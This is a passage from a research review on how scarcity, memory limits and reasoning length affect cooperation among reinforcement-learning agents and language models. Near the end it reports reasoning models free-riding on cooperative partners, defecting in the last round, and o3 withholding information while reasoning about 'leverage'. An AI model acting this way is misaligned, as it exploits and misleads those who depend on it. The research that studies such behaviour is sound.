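Leibo and colleagues put two players on a grid with a patch of apples. An apple is worth 1 unit of reward, disappears when a player collects it and grows back after a set delay. At each step a player can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove a rival from the game for a set number of steps. A hit brings neither player a reward or penalty, so the only reason to fire is to get more apples.

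Each agent learned with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s*. Training repeatedly corrects this estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α × [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s*′ is the next situation, and the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there. The factor α scales each correction, and γ, normally 0.99, discounts a reward for each step it is delayed. Firing earns no immediate reward, so its estimated value can rise only through the apples the agent picks later, while its rival is away.

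Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a removed player stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often agents fired, relative to the time both players were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarce and when removals lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it. When apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, the agents did not learn to attack.

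This is direct evidence that scarcity during training can produce exploitation, because the experimenters changed the supply of apples and the agents' policies changed with it. But agents in Gathering cannot give apples away, so scarcity could not have led to sharing in this game. The most cooperative thing an agent can do is leave its rival alone.

To estimate the payoffs, Leibo and colleagues used policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as the cooperators and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as the defectors. Most of the social dilemmas they found this way were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed motivates defection because an attacker has the chance to get all the apples. Fear motivates it because a peaceful agent that meets an attacker gets none, while two attackers tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

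### An illustration of when attacking pays

A toy calculation, which is not part of the study, shows why aggression should vanish when apples are plentiful and why extreme scarcity is harder to predict. Suppose each of two agents can pick at most one apple per step, and the field yields *a* apples per step. If they split the harvest evenly, each gets min(1, *a*/2). An agent on its own gets min(1, *a*). Removing the rival therefore gains it

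min(1, *a*) − min(1, *a*/2)

apples per step. At *a* = 2 the gain is zero, because both agents can already pick as fast as they are able. It peaks at half an apple when *a* = 1. Below that it is *a*/2, so it shrinks as the field gets poorer and there is less to take over.

Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on what the attacker gives up to make it. Suppose a removal lasts 25 steps. In one version of the game, an attack uses energy worth 2 apples. In another, the attacker loses only the five steps it spends chasing and aiming, during which it picks no apples.

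| Apples per step (*a*) | Gain over 25 steps | Net gain, fixed cost of 2 apples | Net gain, cost of 5 lost steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −2 | −5 |
| 1.5 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 4.25 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1 |

With the fixed penalty, attacking stops being worthwhile once the field yields less than 0.16 apples per step. When the penalty is lost time instead, attacking remains worthwhile however poor the field gets, because the loss and the gain shrink together. An agent that gives up five steps of harvest to double its harvest for 25 steps still comes out ahead.

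In Requejo and Camacho's evolutionary models, theft used up the thief's stored resources, so shortage could make it unprofitable. In Gathering, attackers lose only time, so extreme scarcity doesn't protect peaceful agents in this way. Leibo and colleagues found that scarcity raised aggression in Gathering, but if firing the beam also used a little energy, aggression might rise and then fall as food runs out.

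An attack can also reduce the group's total harvest. At *a* = 1.5, two peaceful agents together pick 1.5 apples per step, while a lone attacker picks only 1, so a third of the harvest goes unpicked. At *a* = 1 or less, one agent can pick everything, so the group loses nothing apart from any loss during the chase. In the worst shortages, then, an attack mostly moves apples from one agent to another. This calculation leaves out missed shots, retaliation and starvation. It also ignores the possibility that a net gain of one apple in 30 steps is too small for a noisy learner to detect.

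### Wolfpack

In Leibo and colleagues' other game, Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The idea is that two wolves can guard the carcass from scavengers that might take it from a lone wolf.

Here Leibo and colleagues varied the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which a wolf counts as present. Increasing either led to more wolves per capture. The agents hunted together in two ways. Some found each other first and then went after the prey, while others found the prey first and waited for their partner before closing in.

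A partner in Gathering takes apples that the agent could have had, whereas a partner in Wolfpack makes the catch worth more. That difference probably matters more than how much reward there is in total. (In both games, the size of the agents' networks, their discounting and their stored experience affected the outcome as well.)

The number of prey in Wolfpack never changed, so the results don't show what happens when prey is scarce. Scarcity could even favor hunting together. Suppose a lone hunt takes 20 steps and waiting for a partner adds 10. Hunting together is then worthwhile if it multiplies each wolf's reward by more than 30/20, or 1.5. If prey is so rare that finding it takes another 40 steps either way, the threshold drops to 70/60, or about 1.17, because the wait is a smaller part of the hunt. These numbers are again only illustrative, and they assume that partners are no harder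 to find than before.

### A commons that the agents empty themselves

In Gathering, apples grow back no matter how many the players take. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead made regrowth depend on what the agents leave behind. In its commons game, an empty spot with no apples within two squares stays empty until the game resets after 1,000 steps. The chance of regrowth per step is 1% with one or two apples nearby, 5% with three or four, and 10% with five or more. An empty spot therefore takes about 10 steps on average to recover in a full patch and about 100 in a nearly bare one.

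A single agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably because it alone bore the consequences of picking too much. With twelve agents, if one leaves an apple unpicked, another may take it. The agents also have a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty.

Individual rewards say little about how such a group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four measures:

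- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If two agents collect 30 and 10 apples, equality is 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest over the whole game gives about 500, and a steady harvest that ends at step 200 gives about 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than sitting out after a hit.

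In the first of three training phases, which lasted roughly 900 episodes, the agents wandered and slowly learned to head for dense patches. The stock stayed healthy, efficiency was near its peak, and the agents learned not to use the beam because it brought them no benefit.

The agents then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map of apples about halfway through each game. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start of training, when they were acting randomly.

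From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered. Apples were almost gone, and agents learned that hitting a rival kept it from taking apples they could take themselves. As they attacked more, peace fell, but efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels. This happened because agents do not eat while sitting out. Keeping three of the twelve out at any time takes 3/25 hits per step, or about one every eight steps, and the stock then has to support only nine harvesters. When Perolat and colleagues trained agents without the beam, the stock often ran out before the end of the game, and sustainability was considerably lower.

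So agents can learn to manage a commons sustainably while becoming more violent. The experimenters would have missed this if they had measured only the stock or only the number of hits. The labels "cooperative" and "exploitative" don't fit the attackers well either, because their attacks raise the group's total but also benefit themselves at the expense of the agents they hit.

The agents also kept attacking as apples became more plentiful, even though they had learned to attack because of a shortage they caused themselves. One reason may be that a hit wins the attacker the apples within reach and also protects those it will pick later. The toy calculation misses the second benefit because it treats the supply as fixed.

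Late in training, an agent did better by attacking, whatever the others did. The group, though, did best when seven agents were peaceful. Some attacks helped the group by removing agents and so relieving pressure on the stock, but individual incentives led to more attacks than the group needed.

Perolat and colleagues then let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the other eleven generally depleted the rest of the map. Like the agent that had a map to itself, the armed agent restrained itself because whatever it left would still be there for it later.

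When every agent had a beam, inequality depended on the terrain. Perolat and colleagues compared maps whose apple regions had one entrance, several entrances or no walls. The easier it was to shut others out, the more unequal the harvest became, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time. The other agents eventually caught up on a map with four equally good regions, but never did when one region was richer than the rest.

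The commons game is weaker evidence about scarcity than Gathering in one respect. Perolat and colleagues kept the regrowth rule fixed, so they linked shortage to attacks by observing one kind of world over time, while the agents were also gaining skill.

### When population follows reward

Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, added a feature that most reinforcement learning lacks: success leads to crowding. They run many copies of a game, called islands, and several species, each a set of agents that share one neural network. A species sends a fraction

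μ(*i*) = *e*^*w*(*i*) / Σ *e*^*w*(*j*)

of its members to island *i*, where the sum runs over all islands. After each episode, the weight *w* goes up for islands where the species earned more than its average and down for the others, with a correction that keeps a few members on the poorer islands. With two islands and a difference of 1 between the weights, about 73% of the species goes to the better one. The total stays at 960 agents to keep the computing cost fixed, so a population can only grow on one island by shrinking on others. A policy that does well on an uncrowded island soon has to work on a crowded one.

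The first test was a game called Clamity, in which agents start as larvae near the centre of a map. An agent can settle at any point and become a clam, which filters food for the rest of the game but can't move. Clams whose shells touch stop feeding. Rich patches lie more than ten steps away, out of sight, and a lone learner never reliably finds them because settling immediately always earns more than settling a moment later. Adding a reward for curiosity did not fix this, but crowding did, because agents that settled on top of each other earned nothing and so learned to swim outwards until some reached the rich patches. Agents trained this way kept going to the patches when tested alone. A fixed population of 32 per island also found them, but less consistently.

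The second game, Allelopathy, has two kinds of shrub that suppress each other's growth. An agent earns more per shrub the longer it sticks to one kind, which rewards specializing. Each kind of specialist also helps the other by eating the shrubs that suppress the other's food. Four species with varying populations earned more in total and per agent than a single species. In one version, specialists in the first shrub can earn at most 8 per shrub and specialists in the second up to 250. Every agent would be better off specializing in the second shrub, but both kinds of specialist do better when the other is present.

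Agents under resource pressure can therefore spread out or divide the work, as well as share or fight. But neither game gives agents a beam or any other way to attack, so it is unclear how many would have moved on if they could have driven off a neighbour. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) say that population pressure drives agents away from poor solutions, but that "cooperative equilibria often remain unattainable" because the search depends on competition.

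Scarcity may also change whom agents cooperate with. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes a survival game in which agents carry genes and are rewarded for others' success in proportion to the genes they share. When food is plentiful, any two agents that share a gene should help each other. When it is scarce, helping a distant relative uses up food that a close relative needs, so cooperation might shrink to pairs that share more than half their genes. This is conjecture, since the paper only outlines the experiment, but it matches the selective feeding that Taylor-Davies and colleagues saw evolve.

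### What holds up with newer methods

The agents of 2017 were simple, and a better learning algorithm might avoid the tragedy. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a fast suite of nine social dilemma games. Most of its agents learn by proximal policy optimisation, a now standard method that adjusts action probabilities directly, in small steps. One of the games, Harvest, is a version of the commons game with seven agents.

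Selfish agents, which each learned from their own apples, still stripped the open map. They left fewer than one apple, compared with about 24 when all seven agents learned from the group's total. Guo and colleagues also tried mixtures, in which each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the other six. An apple that another agent picks counts *k* times as much as one the agent picks itself when *s* = 1/(1 + 6*k*).

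| Weight on others' apples (*k*) | Share of own reward kept | Mean return, open map | Mean return, map with rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67 | 71 |
| 0.25 | 40% | 70 | 191 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 283 | 311 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 393 | 323 |
| 1 | 14% | 420 | 338 |

On the open map, agents that gave away 60% of their reward did hardly better than completely selfish ones. A single agent that takes the last apple in a patch ruins the patch for everyone, so mild concern for others does not help much. On the map with rooms, giving away 60% nearly tripled the return, presumably because a greedy agent has to find the next room before it can strip it too.

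The late recovery that Perolat and colleagues saw does not appear in these results. One possible reason is that agents hit by the beam respawn, and if they can return quickly, hits do little to reduce the number of harvesters. Another is that apples grow back more slowly. A spot with one apple nearby has a 0.1% chance of regrowth per step, a tenth of the earlier figure, so regrowth would take about 1,000 steps on average. Guo and colleagues kept the regrowth rates fixed, and comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of slower regrowth because they also used new maps, fewer agents and a different algorithm.

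*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) reports another case in which learning leaves a group worse off than random behaviour. Its agents live on a ring of 64 patches. The 448 cooperators always produce a resource and the 192 defectors never do, but all of them consume it. The agents learn only where to move, and crowding lowers their welfare. When only the cooperators learned, they gathered on the richest patches and total welfare fell to 1,759, compared with 2,199 under random movement. The benefit from the resource rose slightly, from 2,998 to 3,066, but the welfare lost to crowding rose from 352 to 858. Moving towards the resource hardly changed how much there was to consume, so its main effect was to increase crowding.

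Zhang and Zhao then penalized each agent during training for the crowding it imposed on others. When both types of agent learned at the same rate, this raised welfare from 1,977 to 2,203, about the same as when agents moved at random. As in Harvest, the agents did better once their rewards included the harm they did to others. However, the experiments varied how fast the agents learned, not how scarce the resource was.

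Some studies change the rewards without making anything scarcer. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained twelve agents in a harvest game with a beam while they rescaled what an apple was worth. In one condition, its value shrank exponentially to under 2% of the original by the end of training, but the apples grew back as before. The baseline agents also normalise returns by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Returns of 10, 20 and 30 and returns of 5, 10 and 15 both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the learner gets the same training signal whether apples are worth a lot or a little. Halving the number of apples, by contrast, would change how much one agent's harvest harms another.

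Schemes for keeping agents cooperative can fail when rewards change. Altmann and colleagues compared methods in which agents reward or penalise each other. One method used fixed-size tokens and worked well until the reward for apples changed, which made the tokens too large or too small. In their own method, agents exchange the difference between their rewards, which in a Prisoner's Dilemma swaps the payoffs of a lone defector and its victim. This method kept working under most changes, but it depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly.

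*In Trust We Survive* (Chen, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) studies conditions closer to a famine. In its Tower game, a platform carrying four units of food moves down past four agents on four floors. Each agent can take 0, 1 or 2 units. It gets a reward equal to what it eats and a penalty if it starves, then moves to a random floor for the next round. Agents using two standard learning methods did not reliably keep the group alive. A third kind of agent also keeps a trust score, which rises after favourable outcomes and falls after harmful ones. The score affects how the agent explores and chooses actions. These agents succeeded more than 90% of the time. After the experimenters forced every agent to be greedy for 200 episodes, the success rate returned to above 90% by about episode 3,000.

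These agents receive no explicit reward for cooperating, but the designers decide what counts as a favourable outcome, and the signals they use include how much food is left. The learner is therefore partly designed to preserve the shared supply. Chen and colleagues also tested only one level of scarcity, four units of food for four agents, where restraint is both necessary and sufficient for everyone to get a unit. With eight units, everyone could take the maximum, and with three, no rule could give everyone a unit in the same round. The result shows that agents can learn to cooperate at the level tested, but not how cooperation changes as food gets scarcer.

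*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) does treat scarcity as a variable. It studies groups of AI agents that must each decide, at every step, whether to try for a shared resource of limited capacity. The agents don't know the capacity or how many others there are, and they lose something with every attempt. When the resource was scarce, reinforcement learning by individual agents made overload more likely, as did mixing different language models, while the formation of "tribes" among the agents made it less likely. The agents do not attack anyone and may overload the resource simply by failing to take turns, so overload is not aggression. But learning from individual reward still made the shortage harder to manage, as it did in the commons game before the agents started shooting.

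## Experiments that limit the agent's own computation, experience and time horizon

An agent can have limited memory, processing power, experience or time horizon, as well as limited food. These limits don't create rivalry by themselves, but they change which behaviours an agent can learn or carry out.

### Machines that cannot count to the last round

Suppose two players know they will play exactly four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as before (*R* = 3, *P* = 1, *T* = 4 and *S* = 0). Neither has a reason to cooperate in round 4, because the other can't retaliate afterwards. Both will therefore defect in round 4 whatever happens earlier, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 3, and so on back to round 1. Players with unlimited computing power defect in every round, however many there are, as long as both know the number.

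Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that this argument can fail when the complexity of the players' strategies is limited. The standard model of such a limit is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, needs two states.

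The best plan against tit-for-tat in the four-round game is to cooperate three times and then defect, which earns 3 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 13 points instead of the 12 from cooperating every round. But this plan takes four states. Tit-for-tat cooperates until the machine defects, so the machine gets the same input after each cooperative round and must be in a different state in round 4 than in round 3 to act differently. If it returns to an earlier state before defecting, it loops and never defects. A machine with three states can defect from round 3 onwards, but that earns only 3 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 11.

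Therefore, no machine with two or three states can score more than 12 points, and two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by switching alone. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, gives the general rule that tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in a game of *n* rounds if every machine must have at least two states and fewer than *n*.

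A looser limit can also allow cooperation. Neyman, in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, restates the 1985 theorem for machines whose number of states lies between the *k*th root and the *k*th power of the number of rounds. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough, some equilibrium has an average payoff within 1/*k* of full cooperation. With *k* = 2, the machines can have as many states as the square of the number of rounds, far more than they need to count every round.

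In the proof sketched by the University of Illinois slides, cooperation survives because each player has to remember the other's opening moves. Each player opens with a randomly chosen sequence of moves, its "business card". The players even out any difference in score, cooperate for a while, and then play back a combination of both cards, over and over. A player that gets the combination wrong faces defection for the rest of the game. Storing the cards uses up the states that a player would need to count the rounds. Cooperation breaks down only if the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the game, in which case the players defect throughout.

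Exploiting a limited opponent also takes a lot of extra capacity. Neyman reports a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath about infinitely repeated zero-sum games between two machines. As both machines grow, the larger one gets no lasting advantage unless its size increases exponentially with the smaller one's.

### When memory has a price

Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modeled players who prefer to use less memory, whereas a cap only sets a maximum. The players repeat the game forever and care mainly about their average payoff, but if two machines earn the same, they prefer the one with fewer states.

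This slight preference is enough to undo tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat machines always cooperate with each other, so they never enter their defecting states. Either player can drop its defecting state without losing any payoff, but the other player then gains by defecting against a machine that can only cooperate. Rubinstein requires each machine to remain the best choice at every stage of the game, and proves that lasting mutual cooperation is then impossible. The players either defect forever or take turns exploiting each other. If they take turns evenly, each averages 2 points per round with the payoffs above. Threats can still work, but only if the states that carry them out are also used in normal play.

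Muhammad and Joseph (2026), in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, charge players an amount λ per round for every state. They find that cooperation can survive a moderate charge if players choose their machines once, at the start. The trick is to open with *N* rounds of mutual defection as a password and cooperate afterwards. This is an equilibrium as long as λ is no larger than

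[*N*(*R* − *P*) − (*T* − *R*)] / [*N*(*N* + 1)].

With the payoffs above, the limit is 0.5 for a password of one or two rounds and lower for longer ones. The one-round version has two states. It defects once, then cooperates as long as its partner does, and returns to the defecting state if the partner defects. The same state now both punishes and gives the password, so a player that drops that state never gets any cooperation.

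At λ = 0.5, each of these machines earns 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 per round. A one-state machine that always defects would alternate between earning 1 and 4 against it, for an average of 2.5, or 2 after subtracting λ. At λ = 0.6, the password machine earns 1.8 and the defector 1.9, so cooperation breaks down. If players can replace their machines in the middle of the game, cooperation breaks down at any λ above 0, because players no longer need the password after the opening.

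But penalizing memory use can also protect cooperation. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) analyzes games with a known last round. In its model, counting rounds requires memory but tit-for-tat does not. If players discount later payoffs by a factor δ per round, defecting in the last of *N* rounds gains 2δ^*N* in its example. With δ at 0.9, that is 0.70 in a game of 10 rounds and 0.01 in a game of 50. In a long enough game, even a very small memory penalty therefore outweighs the gain from counting rounds, and tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. If only one player is penalized for memory, that player can still use tit-for-tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects, so the penalized player loses out only in that round.

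The effect of a complexity penalty therefore depends on which part of a strategy it makes unprofitable. In Rubinstein's game it is the ability to punish, and in *Algorithmic Rationality* it is the ability to count. The effect also depends on the details of the model. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, prove that if players can choose their machines at random, penalising memory no longer rules out any outcome that is possible without the penalty. Muhammad and Joseph also mention an evolutionary version by Binmore and Samuelson in which small complexity penalties have the opposite effect to Rubinstein's, because stable outcomes there must maximise the players' total payoff.

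These are results about where rational players could settle. They don't tell us where agents that learn by trial and error end up.

### Small networks learn the simpler behaviour

Leibo and colleagues trained agents under limits of this kind. They varied three properties of the agents themselves, as well as the supply of apples in Gathering and the bonus for joint captures in Wolfpack.

| Change to the agents | Gathering | Wolfpack |
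|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More attacks | More joint hunting |
| Less discounting of later rewards | More attacks | More lone hunting |
| More stored experience | Fewer attacks | More joint hunting |

Larger networks made agents more aggressive in the apple-picking game and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. An agent that only picks apples can mostly ignore its rival, but an attacker has to line up a beam with a moving target. In Wolfpack, a lone hunter can ignore its partner, while joint hunters have to coordinate. In both games, agents with small networks tended towards the behaviour that takes less account of the other agent.

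This suggests the hypothesis that limited capacity favours the simpler norm, whether that norm is cooperative or exploitative. One could not predict this from the payoffs alone, since both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the hypothesis is right, tight limits should favour grabbing when grabbing takes a single action and sharing requires keeping track of who has given what to whom.

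Among the automata, however, always defecting is as simple as always cooperating, because each takes one state, and only the defector is safe from exploitation. A simple and kind norm probably lasts only if it is difficult to exploit. Exploitation is difficult in Gathering when the rival's network is also too small to learn to aim well. The evidence for the hypothesis comes from only two network sizes in two games, and the default network had just two hidden layers of 32 units.

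The result for discounting is less intuitive, because in the theory of repeated games patience usually helps cooperation by making a player care more about future retaliation. In Gathering, patience can also favor attacking, since the attacker gives up apples now to have more later. In the toy calculation from the previous section, the field yields one apple per step, and the attacker loses half an apple per step during a five-step chase, then gains half an apple per step for 25 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the attack has a net value of about 8.1 apples when the agent decides. At 0.9 the net value is 0.7, and at 0.8 it is -0.9.

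A short horizon can therefore prevent aggression if the benefits of aggression take time to arrive. Patience made no difference when apples were very plentiful. Leibo and colleagues do not explain why patience also led to more lone hunting in Wolfpack.

One experiment varied experience by letting agents store and learn from the last 1,000,000 steps instead of the last 100,000, or about 1,000 games instead of 100. The paper suggests that extra experience helps agents dodge the beam more than aim it, and gives wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate. But the agents with more storage learned partly from how their partners had behaved hundreds of games earlier, which may have slowed any escalation. The experiment can't separate the effect of more data from the effect of older data.

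### Longer reasoning in language models

The closest equivalent for a language model is a limit on how much it can write before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) varied this limit for OpenAI's GPT-4o in a one-shot public goods game, the common-pot game from the studies of people. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them all or contributes them all to a pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among the four. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, so keeping them always leaves a player with more points, but all four players double their points if everyone contributes.

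When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to work through five or six reasoning steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the cooperation rate was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and decide again had a similar effect. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had no instruction to maximise its own points.

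Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. The table shows how often the models cooperated in 100 trials of each game.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Public goods game | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
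| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → same model with extended thinking | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 |

The drop is proportionally smallest for Claude, the only pair in which both versions are the same model. In the other pairs, the reasoning model also had different training, which may account for part of the difference. Claude's result shows that a model can reason at length and still cooperate.

Li and Shirado had models play ten rounds in groups of four. Players in all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and players in all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, and GPT-4o cooperated less as the rounds went on. o1 also cooperated more when each player started with more points, so scarcity directly made a model with fixed weights less cooperative, though the effect was small.

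*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer public goods game, in which seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. In each round, each copy receives 20 tokens and chooses between a group whose members can pay to reward or punish one another and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and in 69% of cases it gave 5 tokens or fewer, which none of the four ordinary models did.

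Their results for o3-mini, however, do not fit the idea that more reasoning means more greed. The model's average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At medium effort, it never gave as little as 5 tokens. At high effort, contributions were more extreme, with 66% at 15 tokens or more and 30% at 5 or fewer. Agents at high effort earned only 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or paid for sanctions. Punishment probably explains much of this loss, since it costs the punisher one token and the target three. The high setting had only one run, so the trend is uncertain.

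### Longer memories and newer models

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) limited memory as well as reasoning. They ran seven open models through four social dilemmas of up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The agents were told that another round would follow with 99% probability, and the prompt asked them to aim for long-term reward. A purely selfish agent therefore had good reason to cooperate, unlike in a one-shot game.

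Agents mostly defected when they could see no history. In most settings, cooperation reached its peak once they could see just a few rounds, which makes sense because tit-for-tat needs only the last move. Longer records reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The open model GPT-OSS-20B went from 92% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with two visible rounds to 21% with 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or higher.

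When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt did not cause the decline. With a long record, one defection stays in view for many rounds and gives the agents a reason to retaliate. Stored experience had the opposite effect in Gathering and Wolfpack, but those agents learned from their records, whereas the language models only read theirs.

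Reasoning often made the problem worse. In the game where reasoning reduced its cooperation most, Llama 3.3 70B with 80 rounds visible always cooperated when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues also finetuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to long-term benefits. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100%, and it also rose in three games not used in the finetuning. They selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of them ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned just to cooperate. Even so, the result suggests that the content of a model's reasoning can matter more than its length.

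Newer models don't seem greedier overall. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Some partners were generous, and others exploited the model, cooperating just enough to keep it cooperating. Claude 3.5, an older model without extended reasoning, cooperated in 57% of rounds and GPT-4o in 43%. The reasoning models Claude 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated in 57%, 54% and 52%.

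The newer models were more selective. They cooperated with generous partners 91% of the time, compared with 74% for the older models, but they cooperated with exploitative partners only 18% of the time. In a control game where cooperating is always best for the player, the newer models always cooperated, while the older ones did so about 60% of the time. *SODE* (2026) reports a similar split. Its reasoning models often calculated the payoffs of a single turn and defected, but with generous partners they settled close to mutual cooperation.

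The last round of these games is the situation the automata theory describes. With a generous partner, GPT-5.2 always defected in round 20, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and displayed emotion. GPT-5.2 evidently could count to the last round and exploit it, but its cooperation did not unravel back to the first round. One reason may be that the scripted partners did not anticipate its defection. De Melo and colleagues point out that the two generations of models differ in much more than reasoning.

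Reasoning can also hurt a group without selfish calculation. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), agents have to coordinate with partners without first agreeing on a convention. Higher reasoning effort lowered the scores of two smaller models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, because they more often invented a convention and assumed that their partner would follow it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) examines a task in which agents lose nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 still withheld information at times, and its private reasoning contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". An agent that considers only its own payoff has no reason either to help or to refuse in this task.

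### Rationed thinking and trained habits

The experiments on reasoning length varied how much a trained model could reason, but did not train a model under a reasoning limit. When GPT-4o answers at once, it relies on habits from its earlier training. Li and Shirado suggest that its generosity comes from reinforcement learning on human feedback, which favours cooperative answers. If so, capping reasoning at run time would increase cooperation because the model's habits are already cooperative. Training under the same cap could replace those habits with whatever short answers earn the most reward, and a selfish answer can be as short as a cooperative one. The agents in Gathering and Wolfpack are much simpler, but they are more relevant to this question because their limits applied from the start of training.

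Studies of people face a similar problem. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people contributed more in a public goods game when they decided quickly, and concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become selfish when they reflect. In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure experiment and found almost no difference in contributions between people told to hurry and people told to wait. The original pattern returned only when they excluded participants who had missed the time limits, but this can itself create a difference by removing different kinds of people from the two groups.

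Bear and Rand's 2016 evolutionary model is closer to training under a resource constraint, because selection takes place while deliberation lowers agents' payoffs. The agents play some Prisoner's Dilemmas once and others repeatedly, so reciprocity can be rewarded. They can act on intuition or accept a penalty, which varies in size, to deliberate and find out which kind of game they are in. If repeated games are common enough, selection favours agents that cooperate by intuition but, when the penalty is small, deliberate and defect in one-shot games. If repeated games are rare, selection favours agents that always defect and never deliberate. Raising the penalty would therefore make the intuitive cooperators defect less in one-shot games, but it would not change how the intuitive defectors behave.

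## Training language models by reinforcement under competition and cost limits

The most direct test of whether scarcity makes language models selfish would be to train copies of one model with different amounts of a resource, then compare how they treat each other. No published study appears to have done this. *The Energy Society* halves the number of jobs, with mixed results, but keeps its models' weights fixed. *Social Priors* (2026) gives models different social training before they fish from a shared lake, but the fish stock doubles every month, up to 100 tons, in all conditions.

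Researchers have trained models to compete for rewards that only one party can get, which is a form of scarcity, and to use fewer tokens, which is a form of efficiency pressure. Both are closer to the question than tests of ordinary chatbots. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues that human ratings reward a model for its answers but give it no payoff inside the interactions it later takes part in. Training on human ratings can make an assistant cooperative without making it sensitive to consequences in a game.

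### Dividing ten coins

Piche and colleagues trained language models in three two-player games of ten rounds each. One is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The prompts label the moves A and B so that models are less likely to recognise the game. In another game, players divide hats, books and balls without talking, and an item can be worth 1 to one player and 10 to the other.

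The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The ten coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. Both players send a message and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request:

coins received = 10 × own request / total requests

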